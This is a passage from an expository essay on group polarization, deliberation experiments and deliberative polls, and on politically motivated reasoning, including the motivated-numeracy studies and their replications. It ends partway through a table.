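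In 1977 Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued that both mechanisms contribute, with comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making it easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were enough to explain the shift. The Macmillan textbook, however, cites a 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg to support the view that both theories have held up over time.

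*Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013), a later experiment, separated arguments from opinions more directly. Participants in separate cubicles decided where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. Each received three arguments, two favouring one town and one favouring the other. For three rounds, a computer paired people who leaned the same way. The two camps did not move apart when partners saw only each other's opinions. When partners passed on arguments, the measure of polarization rose by 1.7 points a round, or 1.9 if they also passed on their opinions. The camps came back together once the computer paired people who leaned in opposite directions.

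The design made this result likely. Everyone who leaned towards town A had received the same argument for town B, so the only new arguments a like-minded partner could offer favoured A. Mäs and Flache also dropped six of their 18 sessions, leaving 96 people, because more than one participant in each had leaned against the balance of the arguments they were given. And because participants were anonymous and discussing an imaginary leisure centre, they had no reputation to protect. So the experiment shows that exchanging arguments can polarize people even when social motives are weak, but it doesn't measure how much those motives matter among colleagues or friends.

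### Two cities and 500 juries

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado, some from mostly liberal Boulder and some from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed three issues that people do care about: global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other, so opinions varied less within each city and differed more between the two. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous opinions became more extreme, so people were not just performing for the group.

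Global warming is partly a factual question, so we can learn something about accuracy from this result even though nobody scored the answers. If two groups start on different sides and move further apart after the same kind of discussion, at least one of them must have moved away from the right answer. The study had only 63 participants, too few to establish how large such shifts usually are. It also cannot separate the two mechanisms, because new arguments and social comparison would both push a like-minded group in the same direction.

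A much larger study found a shift that did not simply follow the group's initial leaning. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade formed more than 500 mock juries from over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens to consider cases about punitive damages, which are sums a defendant must pay as punishment. When people rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as usual. When they named a sum of money, the jury's award was systematically higher than its median juror's figure before deliberation.

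Sunstein and colleagues attribute this "severity shift" to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Mock criminal trials show a similar asymmetry, but it favours leniency. In both settings, one side can have an advantage in the argument unrelated to the facts of the case.

Arithmetic may explain some of the severity shift. An award cannot go below zero but has no upper limit, so one juror can name an enormous sum. If six jurors propose $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $5 million, the median is $250,000 but the mean is $1 million. A jury that averaged its members' figures would award far more than the median even if nobody had made a persuasive argument.

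Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic. Averaging across separate groups, as Navajas and colleagues did with estimates, can't correct this because a defendant faces only one jury.

### How sensible people can split into camps

People don't have to be foolish to become more extreme in these groups. The three neighbours behaved sensibly, and researchers have built models in which sensible people become more extreme and even split into hostile-looking camps.

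Simple models of influence don't produce such camps. If people always move towards the average of their own opinion and someone else's, nobody can go beyond the most extreme opinion held at the start, and the population drifts towards consensus unless some parts of it never talk to others. Many modellers produced camps by assuming that people also move away from those they dislike or disagree with. Mäs and Flache thought the experimental evidence for this was mixed, and looked for an explanation that didn't need that assumption.

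In one model, a person's opinion is the average of the arguments she has in mind, with each argument in favour counted as +1 and each one against as −1. At each step she talks to someone, learns one of that person's arguments and forgets the argument that has gone longest without being mentioned. She is more likely to talk to people whose opinions are similar to hers. In one simulation, 100 people all started exactly neutral, each with five randomly chosen arguments for and five against. Someone who learns a new argument in favour and forgets one against moves to (6 − 4)/10, or +0.2. She then mostly talks to others who have moved the same way and can give her more arguments for that side. After 30,000 conversations, almost everyone was at one extreme or the other, in two camps of roughly equal size.

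In Mäs and Flache's simulations, groups split only when people strongly preferred to talk to those who agreed with them. They varied the strength of that preference from 0 to 8 and ran 500 simulations of 20-person groups at each level. Below level 3, every group reached consensus. At level 3, one of the 500 groups split, and splits became more common as the preference grew stronger. When the preference was weaker, people talked to the other side often enough to bring its arguments back to their own.

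In the simulations in *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018), groups can split into opposing camps even when every member hears everything that is said. Each group has 50 members, and there are 500 reasons of varying strength for and against a claim, such as that a defendant is guilty. At each step, one member tells the whole group one of her reasons. Each member believes whichever side has the greater total strength among the reasons she remembers. In most of the simulations she can remember only seven, so she forgets one whenever she hears an eighth. The table shows what happens under different rules for forgetting, and when members receive new reasons from outside during the discussion.

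| What members forget | Discussion only | With new reasons from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unlimited memory) | All share the same reasons after about 61,000 steps | After about 370 steps |
| A reason at random | After about 3,600 steps | Never, but no camps form |
| The weakest reason | After about 800 steps | After about 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against their own view | All reach the same view in 45 of 1,000 runs | In none of 1,000 runs |

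Under the last rule, groups usually split into two camps that grew further apart. New outside information helped groups with unlimited memory agree much sooner, but it made the camps under this rule more extreme and more equal in size. Better memory did not reliably prevent the split. When members could remember 50 of 100 reasons, 68% of groups still polarized, and 82% did when they also received outside information. Longer memories did reduce polarization in the model by Mäs and Flache, and tended to reduce it in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation in which people who remember more of their own past statements are more firmly anchored to them.

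Singer and colleagues argue that it is rational for someone with a limited memory to forget reasons against their own view, although this sounds like bias. They imagine Ada, who can remember four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and 6 and 8 against it, so she rejects it by 14 to 13. She then hears a new reason of strength 5 for the claim, and all five reasons together support it by 18 to 14. She can keep only four. If she forgets the weakest reason, she loses the one she has just heard and rejects the claim again, although she could see a moment earlier that her evidence supported it. If she forgets the weakest reason against the claim, she keeps the conclusion that all the evidence favoured.

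Ada's conclusion stays the same, but she becomes far too confident in it. After forgetting a reason of strength 6 on the other side, she has 18 points for the claim and 8 against, a margin of 10 instead of 4. Suppose she then hears another reason against the claim, with strength 9. The reasons she remembers still favour the claim, by 18 to 17, so she forgets the opposing reason of strength 8, leaving 18 to 9. If she had remembered everything, the total would be 18 to 23, and she would reject the claim. She followed a rule that looked reasonable at each step and ended up confident of the wrong conclusion. Someone who heard the same reasons in a different order could have reached the opposite conclusion.

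Singer and colleagues say they want to show how rational polarization could occur, not to show that it explains actual politics. In both models, the simulated people cannot find a flaw in an argument and reject it. People who understood the married-person puzzle did this, and it mattered a great deal in the puzzle experiments. The models therefore fit best where listeners cannot expose a bad argument, which is common in judgmental tasks.

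### Where the mistake comes in

Ada mistakenly treats the reasons she remembers as a fair sample of the reasons she has heard. Members of a like-minded group can make a similar mistake about the reasons they hear from each other.

The simplest version is to count the same evidence more than once. In probability theory, people update the odds of a claim by multiplying them by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

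odds afterwards = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃.

Each *L* is how many times more likely one would be to come across that evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying them is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose Ben thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three friends each give him a piece of evidence with an *L* of 2. If the three pieces are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three friends are repeating the same newspaper article, Ben has only one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%.

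Repetition seems to make people's attitudes more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their attitude repeatedly became more extreme, particularly in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. They may have counted the same argument several times, or become more committed to a position the more often they defended it. But repetition can be informative. If three people independently find the same flaw in a contract, the flaw is more likely to be real.

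Selection is harder to spot, because every argument can be new and true. Suppose that Carla's friends mention only arguments in favour of a policy, and that clever people can think of six good arguments for almost any policy. Hearing six is then about as likely if the policy is foolish as if it is wise, so *L* is close to 1 and she should hardly change her mind. She would learn more from how long her friends took to find the sixth argument, or from what their opponents would have said. The three neighbours are in a better position, because they also told each other the arguments against closing the street. But if they became friends because they all dislike cars, even their complete pool of arguments may be one-sided.

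A group member can notice the problem by asking whether she could have predicted her change of mind. If she updates by the standard rules, her confidence in a claim *H* before a meeting must equal the average of the confidence she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(*H*) = Σ P(*e*) × P(*H* | *e*),

where *e* stands for each of the things she might hear. If she is 60% confident now and knows that an evening with her political friends will leave her 80% confident whatever they say, something has gone wrong. Either she already has grounds for 80%, or she is going to give their arguments too much weight.

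The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that predictable shifts in opinion can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is not obvious how a rational person would respond to it. Assuming that a rational person can expect to benefit from taking evidence into account, he proves that such shifts can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous. MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?* gives the example of someone looking for flaws in a study. If she finds one, she has clear evidence against the study, but if she finds none, she may not know whether the study is sound or she missed something. People who look for flaws mainly in the other side's studies could therefore drift towards their own side without being irrational. Political arguments are often ambiguous in this way, so some of what happens in like-minded groups may be rational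 on Dorst's account, but counting one newspaper article three times is still a mistake.

Double counting and one-sided selection can also distort answers to value-laden questions. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira had people discuss in writing for ten minutes how to distribute resources, and their preferences became significantly more egalitarian. We have no answer key for judging whether this was an improvement, but an experimenter could test whether people would have moved as far after reading each argument just once, together with the arguments a less egalitarian group would have raised.

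## Does discussion work better when members disagree at the start?

A like-minded group can hear the arguments it leaves out by bringing in people who would make them. Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore use this idea in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012) to explain why political discussion improves people's beliefs in some studies and only hardens them in others. Their paper applies Mercier's argumentative theory of reasoning to democratic debate.

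### Who checks the reasons

That theory predicts that people will favour their own side when they produce reasons. This bias does little harm if they disagree, because each is motivated to find the flaws that the other missed. For example, Ana argues for her view, Ben examines her argument from his own point of view and replies, and Ana then examines his reply from hers.

When everyone agrees, members have little reason to look for flaws in each other's arguments. They strengthen those arguments or add new ones, and their biases add up. Mercier and Landemore don't count this as deliberation. By their definition, two actors reciting the transcript of a debate aren't deliberating either, because neither is weighing the arguments.

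If this is right, people who disagree and listen to each other should end up with sounder beliefs, and their views should move closer together. These are separate predictions. If two people start equally far from the truth on opposite sides, meeting in the middle makes both right, but if one was already right, the compromise makes her wrong. Researchers studying political discussion can easily measure whether views converge, but can rarely measure whether beliefs improve. Mercier and Landemore doubt, for example, that anyone will ever know for certain whether the 2008 bank bailouts were the best response to the crisis. They instead cite the general opinion of observers, including experts, that citizens who deliberated ended up better informed and more convincing. This is weak evidence, since people who organise or attend such events may be inclined to think well of them.

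### Disagreement and accuracy

Factual estimates allow a better test. Mercier and Landemore describe a 1989 experiment in which Sniezek and Henry asked people about the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them did better than their best member. Groups whose members had disagreed more beforehand did best.

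Some of that benefit would appear even if nobody spoke. For any set of guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

Suppose the true figure is 50 and three people guess 20, 40 and 60. Their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 367. The squared error of their average guess is lower than this by the variance of the guesses, 267, which leaves 100. If all three had made the same guess, averaging would have gained them nothing. Disagreement therefore helps a group beat its typical member even if nobody examines the reasons behind the guesses. But many of the more accurate answers in the experiment lay outside the range of the members' first guesses. An average of those guesses can't fall outside their range, so those groups must have combined what they knew in some other way.

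Like-minded people can also improve their estimates by exchanging only numbers. Suppose the true figure is 10 and three people who share a bias guess 12, 20 and 40, which average 24. They see the average and revise their guesses.

| How they revise | New guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to 24 | 18, 22, 32 | 24 |
| The least accurate person moves furthest | 12, 21, 32 | 21.7 |
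| The most accurate person moves furthest | 18, 21, 40 | 26.3 |

The average improves only if people with better guesses change them less than others do. This is plausible when those people know they are well informed, but it fails when the most stubborn person is the most mistaken. If people only move towards the average, nobody in this group will guess below 12, so they can reduce their shared bias but not remove it.

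Exchanging arguments can correct a bias completely, as when someone who knows the right method explains it, but it can also make the bias worse. Learning that a friend guessed 40 gives someone no new reason to guess 50, but hearing a friend's argument for a high figure does, and a like-minded group may have many such arguments and few on the other side. This fits Mäs and Flache's leisure-centre experiment, in which the two camps moved further apart when they exchanged arguments but not when they exchanged only opinions. The question of whether the town needs a leisure centre at all has no true value that better-informed people could start closer to, so exchanging numbers would only bring people's answers closer together.

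### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

A Finnish experiment in 2012 compared like-minded and mixed groups. Researchers surveyed adults around the city of Turku about immigration and scored their attitudes from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favour). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the others to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in surveys. Each mixed group had four opponents and four supporters. 207 people spent a day listening to a factual briefing and then talking in small groups. A moderator in each group read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

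| | Opponents of immigration | Supporters of immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | 4.33 → 6.12 | No significant change |
| Like-minded groups | 5.05 → 5.72 | Slightly more in favour |
| Control group | Up 0.49 | Down 0.51 |

Opponents of immigration moved much further towards supporting it when they talked to supporters than when they talked only to each other. Supporters did not move towards opponents, so the mixed groups converged only because the opponents moved. Surprisingly, opponents in like-minded groups also became more favourable to immigration, when group polarization should have made them more hostile.

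This is less surprising given that opponents in the control group, who discussed nothing, also became more favourable, by 0.49 points. Regression to the mean is one likely reason. When researchers select people with strong views on a first survey, some will have scored high or low partly by chance, and will score nearer the middle next time. Allowing for the control group's change, like-minded opponents moved by only about 0.2 points and opponents in mixed groups by about 1.3. The same correction makes the like-minded supporters look more polarized, because their scores rose while those of supporters in the control group fell.

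Three weeks later the like-minded opponents had become even more favourable, reaching 6.15. The researchers did not survey the control group again then, so this further change is harder to interpret. Some opponents may also have felt uncomfortable expressing hostility to immigrants, although the surveys were anonymous. The most hostile people the researchers invited tended not to turn up.

Mixed groups gained no more factual knowledge than other groups. Correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63% on average, with similar gains in every type of group. But the gains came on questions covered in a briefing that everyone had seen, so the questions mostly tested whether people remembered it.

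It is hard to tell in advance who will become more extreme. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) looked at individuals in a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration. Those who became more extreme and those who became more moderate had similar social backgrounds and similar cognitive and emotional profiles.

The like-minded groups in Turku may have avoided strong polarization because of the rules and moderators. *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"; Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a second Finnish experiment, held in 2014, that tested this with 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland. All the groups were like-minded, and everyone received the same neutral information. Half had discussion rules and a moderator who enforced them, and half talked freely.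 On a 14-point scale, the free groups became more extreme by 0.31 points, while the moderated groups became less extreme by 0.16.

The facts alone evidently did not prevent polarization, since the free groups had them too. But the shifts were small, as 0.31 points is about 2% of the scale. Among opponents of Swedish, the free groups' shift could have been due to chance. The researchers' statistical tests treated individuals as independent, although people in the same group influence each other, so the results are less certain than they appear. Every moderated group had both rules and a moderator, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

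*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same experiment, on attitudes to a linguistic minority, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

If the effect is real, members don't need to disagree, as long as something prompts them to examine their arguments as an opponent would. That would make like-minded groups more useful. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund point out in *Talking with like-minded people* that these groups can also serve as protected spaces for people who find political disagreement hard to face and might otherwise stay out of politics.

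### Deliberative polls

The largest body of evidence on mixed groups comes from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree. They then survey everyone again in private. The groups do not vote or try to reach a decision.

One of these events, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* how the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with many people at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26.

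On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, although some of the movements were tiny, so the parties did not usually get closer by compromising.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |

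On refugees, Democrats moved away from the Republicans' starting position, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. If people had only been polite or split the difference, the two parties would have moved towards each other. Something at the event seems to have moved both parties in the same direction. It may have been good arguments, but it could also have been a slant in the briefing materials that the organisers missed, or a shared sense of what was acceptable to say.

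Fishkin and colleagues also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions at about the same times and barely changed their answers. This rules out explanations such as events in the news or the effect of answering the same questions twice. Someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so the most extreme participants were bound to look more moderate if they changed at all. However, they moderated significantly more than similar people in the control group on all 26 proposals, so the limits of the scale don't fully explain the change.

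But the control group received no briefing, met no experts and did not spend a weekend with strangers from the other party, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the whole event, not of discussion alone. Fishkin and colleagues reply that when earlier polls gave people only the information, their opinions changed little or not at all. Even if discussion was essential, the event had no like-minded groups for comparison, so we don't know how much the political mix contributed. The Turku experiment has far fewer participants, but it is better evidence on that point.

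Fishkin and colleagues mention that some effects had faded in later surveys, while others, including those on how people intended to vote, were still large more than a year later. On a teaching page, PolicyEd (2022) asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views".

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 deliberative polls from several countries, giving 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. They put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each group's polarization as

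*P* = (average after − average before) × *S*,

where *S* is +1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. The average was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle, and only 45% of the pairings showed any polarization.

They also looked for homogenization, meaning that members' views become more alike. This happened in about 60% of cases, but the average effect was tiny. They also tested for domination, which they defined as a shift in the group's average towards the initial views of its male, better-educated or richer members. Groups moved that way slightly less than half the time. Better-educated members moved further towards the views of the less educated than the less educated moved towards theirs.

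These averages are close to zero even though the typical individual moved by about a fifth of the scale. Luskin and colleagues argue that conformity and social status would have pushed groups in predictable directions, so the lack of a pattern suggests that people were mostly weighing the arguments. However, people who changed their minds at random would also have produced averages near zero. Luskin and colleagues want to know whether discussion brings people closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and thought, but they acknowledge that nobody can observe those views.

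Their main analysis also compares surveys from before and after the event without control groups, so regression to the mean could look like moderation and hide a small amount of real polarization.

Mixed membership is only one possible reason why these groups polarized so little. Deliberative polls also discourage shows of hands and never ask a group to agree, whereas a jury has to reach agreement. Luskin and colleagues think all of these features matter, but they cannot tell from their data how much each one contributes. Another study of designed small groups, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, found that participants who considered the discussion well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This may mean that good information persuades people, or that people judge a discussion to be well informed because it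 persuaded them.

### Sincere and assigned opponents

Mercier and Landemore suggest polling members before they talk. If everyone agrees, the group can skip the discussion, which would probably just make members more extreme, or appoint a devil's advocate to argue for the other side.

Their own theory gives reasons to expect less from an assigned opponent than from a sincere one. Mercier and Landemore note in a footnote that an opponent is typically much better placed to find arguments for her side than someone who has to imagine them. A devil's advocate has to work against her own bias when looking for objections, and may stop at the first one that sounds respectable.

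An advocate who secretly agrees with Ana is also poorly placed to judge Ana's replies, because the advocate will probably find them convincing. Ben, who really disagrees, examines Ana's answer from his own point of view and keeps objecting if it fails to satisfy him. With the advocate, the group hears an objection followed by a reply that nobody has properly tested, and may end up more confident than if no one had objected.

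How much a dissenter's sincerity matters should depend on the question. A devil's advocate who points out that the unmarried-or-married puzzle has only two cases has given a complete argument, so her sincerity is irrelevant. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, printed arguments persuaded people without an author present. On a judgmental question, listeners may also want to know whether a sensible person who has thought about it finds the argument convincing, and only a sincere opponent gives them some evidence of that.

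An assigned role does at least give people permission to object. Someone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid annoying her colleagues, but she can voice them freely if objecting is her job. People can also get some of the benefit of disagreement alone. Mercier and Landemore cite a series of experiments in which trying to consider other opinions reduced or removed the overconfidence and polarization that solitary thinking often produces.

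### Differences in opinion, information and values

So far "mixed" has meant that members hold different opinions, but people can agree on a conclusion and still know different things. In Stasser and Titus's study of student-government candidates, only the members' combined facts favoured the best candidate, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. The members could all hold the same opinion even though they knew different facts that could have led to useful disagreement.

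Groups tend to miss such information even when nobody is biased. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. If *k* people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − 0.7^*k*.

A fact that all five members of a group know has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The discussion will therefore consist mostly of facts everyone already knew. If a new fact does come up, members have to remember it and give it enough weight, while the familiar facts favour the conclusion they already prefer.

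This exposes a weakness in the suggestion to poll members first. The members of a hidden-profile group may all name the same candidate, and if they then skip the discussion, they lose their only chance of finding out they are wrong. The loss may be small, since most such groups fail to find the best candidate even after discussion. They would do better to ask each member what she knows before asking whom she prefers.

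People also learn different facts depending on whom they talk to. Mercier and Landemore describe a 2003 study by Hansen in which people received new information about a political issue. When they discussed it with family and friends, they learned more facts that supported their own position. Over a deliberative weekend with people who disagreed, they learned more facts that supported the other side.

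A group with a mix of opinions can still lack important information. America in One Room had Democrats and Republicans in roughly the same proportions as the electorate, but it had no undocumented immigrants, because every participant was a registered voter. Some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and could describe their situation second-hand. The group's geographical mix seems to have affected opinions on the minimum wage. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum partly because of concerns that a single national figure would ignore local differences. Someone who wants low-paid workers to be better off can change her mind about the policy after hearing this without changing her values.

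A difference in values may survive any amount of shared information. Two people can agree on how much money a tax would raise and who would pay it, and still disagree about whether it is fair. In Dallas, average support for repealing the estate tax, which applied to individuals who died with at least $11 million, went from 3.33 to 3.27 among Democrats and from 5.66 to 5.42 among Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 10. Perhaps the two groups disagreed about whether people have a right to pass on everything they own, or perhaps nobody told them anything new about the tax. The ratings measure how strongly people supported repeal but not why, so the small changes fit both explanations.

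## Do people reason toward the conclusion their political side prefers?

The discussions in Turku and Dallas could help only if participants gave the other side's arguments a fair hearing. Many psychologists doubt that people do this when the subject is political. They call it motivated reasoning when someone's wish to reach a particular conclusion steers their thinking. Most people want to be right, but they may also want a certain answer to be true. They then look hard for faults in the evidence against it and accept the evidence for it too easily.

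The myside bias that Mercier and Sperber describe mainly affects the reasons people produce. If political loyalty also distorts how people judge arguments, it would do more harm, because even a sincere opponent may do little to change their minds.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The classic evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one with evidence that the death penalty deters murder and one with evidence that it does not. The students rated how convincing each study was and how far their own view had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

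| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading the same two studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Opponents rated the study on their own side close to zero, so their preference for it came mainly from rating the other one harshly.

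The students saw each study's result first, and later its methods, the objections of critics and the replies. As Guess and Coppock (2020) point out in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, both sides initially moved toward whichever result they had just read. They split only after reading the details, which gave them something to find fault with.

In 2006 Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science. They concluded that people often cannot stop their existing attitudes from influencing how they respond to new information.

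### How a false belief can be useful

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people may want to believe something false about crime or the climate because such beliefs can mark them as members of a social or political group. Someone who rejects her group's view may lose friends, trust or even work. Motivated reasoning that keeps her beliefs in line with the group's is called identity-protective cognition.

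To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose that a sound climate policy would be worth $10,000 to every citizen, and that one citizen's change of mind raises the chance of adopting it by one in 100 million. Her expected gain from believing the truth is a hundredth of a cent. If she loses even one friend over her new belief, she is worse off. But if everyone in the country keeps a false belief for this reason, they may all lose the $10,000. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal and together they ruin the pasture.

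The argument for identity-protective cognition has a gap, because someone who disagrees with her friends could avoid the social consequences by keeping quiet or pretending to agree. Identity-protective cognition makes sense only if sincerely believing is easier or more convincing than pretending. That is plausible for someone who talks about politics with her friends every week, but less so for someone who rarely does.

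Kahan and colleagues also stress that few factual beliefs become badges of political identity. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. On such questions, people who understand science better probably use that understanding to get closer to the truth.

If political disputes about facts come from loyalty, as the theory holds, the people who reason best with numbers may disagree most, because they are better at finding support for what their side believes. If the disputes came from poor understanding of science, those people should disagree least.

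### The skin cream and the gun ban

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed each person the results of an invented experiment. One version was about a new cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
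| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. A larger share of patients got better without the cream, but two shortcuts suggest that it works. Far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), though only because many more people used it.

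Other participants saw the same counts with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked and the shortcuts suggested that it didn't. In two further versions, the counts were of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. American liberals tend to expect such a ban to reduce crime, while conservatives tend to expect an increase.

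Across all four versions of the problem, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream version, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, but 75% of the most numerate tenth did. On the gun ban version, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much numeracy helped people on each side. The table compares someone who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with someone who answered three.

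| Advantage of the more numerate person on the gun ban | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republican | 21 points | 3 points |

The margins of error are between 16 and 20 points, so the figures in the last column could easily be zero. Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer suited their side. As a result, the more numerate partisans disagreed more about what the data showed. Among the more numerate, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 points more likely to give it than people whose politics did not. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so it could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

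Kahan and colleagues think the pattern arises because people stop reasoning when they reach an answer they like. A numerate liberal sees that crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and fell in 75, which suggests that the ban failed. She dislikes this answer, so she works out the percentages and finds that crime rose in a larger share of the cities without the ban. A numerate conservative likes the first answer and stops there. When the headings are swapped, so that the ban at first seems to have worked, he does the extra work and she stops early. A less numerate person may dislike the first answer just as much but be unable to find the correct one.

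The participants all worked alone. If the numerate liberal and conservative had looked at the table together, one of them would have had a reason to work out the shares however the headings were arranged, and could have demonstrated the answer to the other. Mercier and Landemore's account of disagreement would predict that such pairs do well, but this experiment does not test that.

### Do the results hold up?

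Other researchers have had trouble repeating the finding about numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. The mixed results include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap. The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning that they set down their predictions and methods of analysis in advance.

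When early replications failed, Kahan and Peters objected that the samples were too small and did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel met this objection. They used the original counts and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

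People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, so political loyalty still seemed to matter. But higher numeracy helped just as much when the correct answer went against their side as when it suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of politics was actually larger among the less numerate half (19 points) than among the more numerate half (2 points), although chance could explain the difference.

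A political gap does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people versions of the problem about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics, even though these were bitterly partisan in the United States.

Many people answer wrongly simply because the problem is hard and they don't give it enough thought. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 adults either the usual table or a display meant to be easier, two bars of equal length coloured to show what share of each group had improved. The share of people who answered correctly was 43% with the table and 56% with the bars. The bars helped about as much on the skin cream problem as on the gun ban problem, which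 suggests that much of the difficulty lay in comparing the shares and had little to do with politics.

Yu and Opfer did not find that numeracy widened the gap between political camps either. But when they grouped participants by what each had expected the data to show, the more numerate were better at reading data that agreed with their expectations and worse at reading data that did not. This happened even with the skin cream, on which no party has a position.

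We should be careful with this last result because Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance, and their participants were right almost exactly half the time overall, as they would have been by guessing. Still, if the same pattern appears with a skin cream, loyalty to a political side cannot be the whole explanation.

### Loyalty or different starting beliefs?

People on opposite political sides usually start with different beliefs as well as different wishes, and either can affect how they treat evidence. A shopper whose groceries come to $900 will check the receipt, but she probably won't if they come to $90. She would prefer to pay less, but she also checks because the total surprises her, as a total of $2 would. Similarly, a liberal may take a second look at data against a gun ban because she expected the ban to work, so the data look mistaken to her.

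Prior beliefs can also explain biased assimilation. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters murder, and an opponent thinks the chance is 20%. They agree that each study has a 50% chance of being sound, that sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so half the time. Each can then use the rules of probability to work out what to believe after reading the two studies.

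| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
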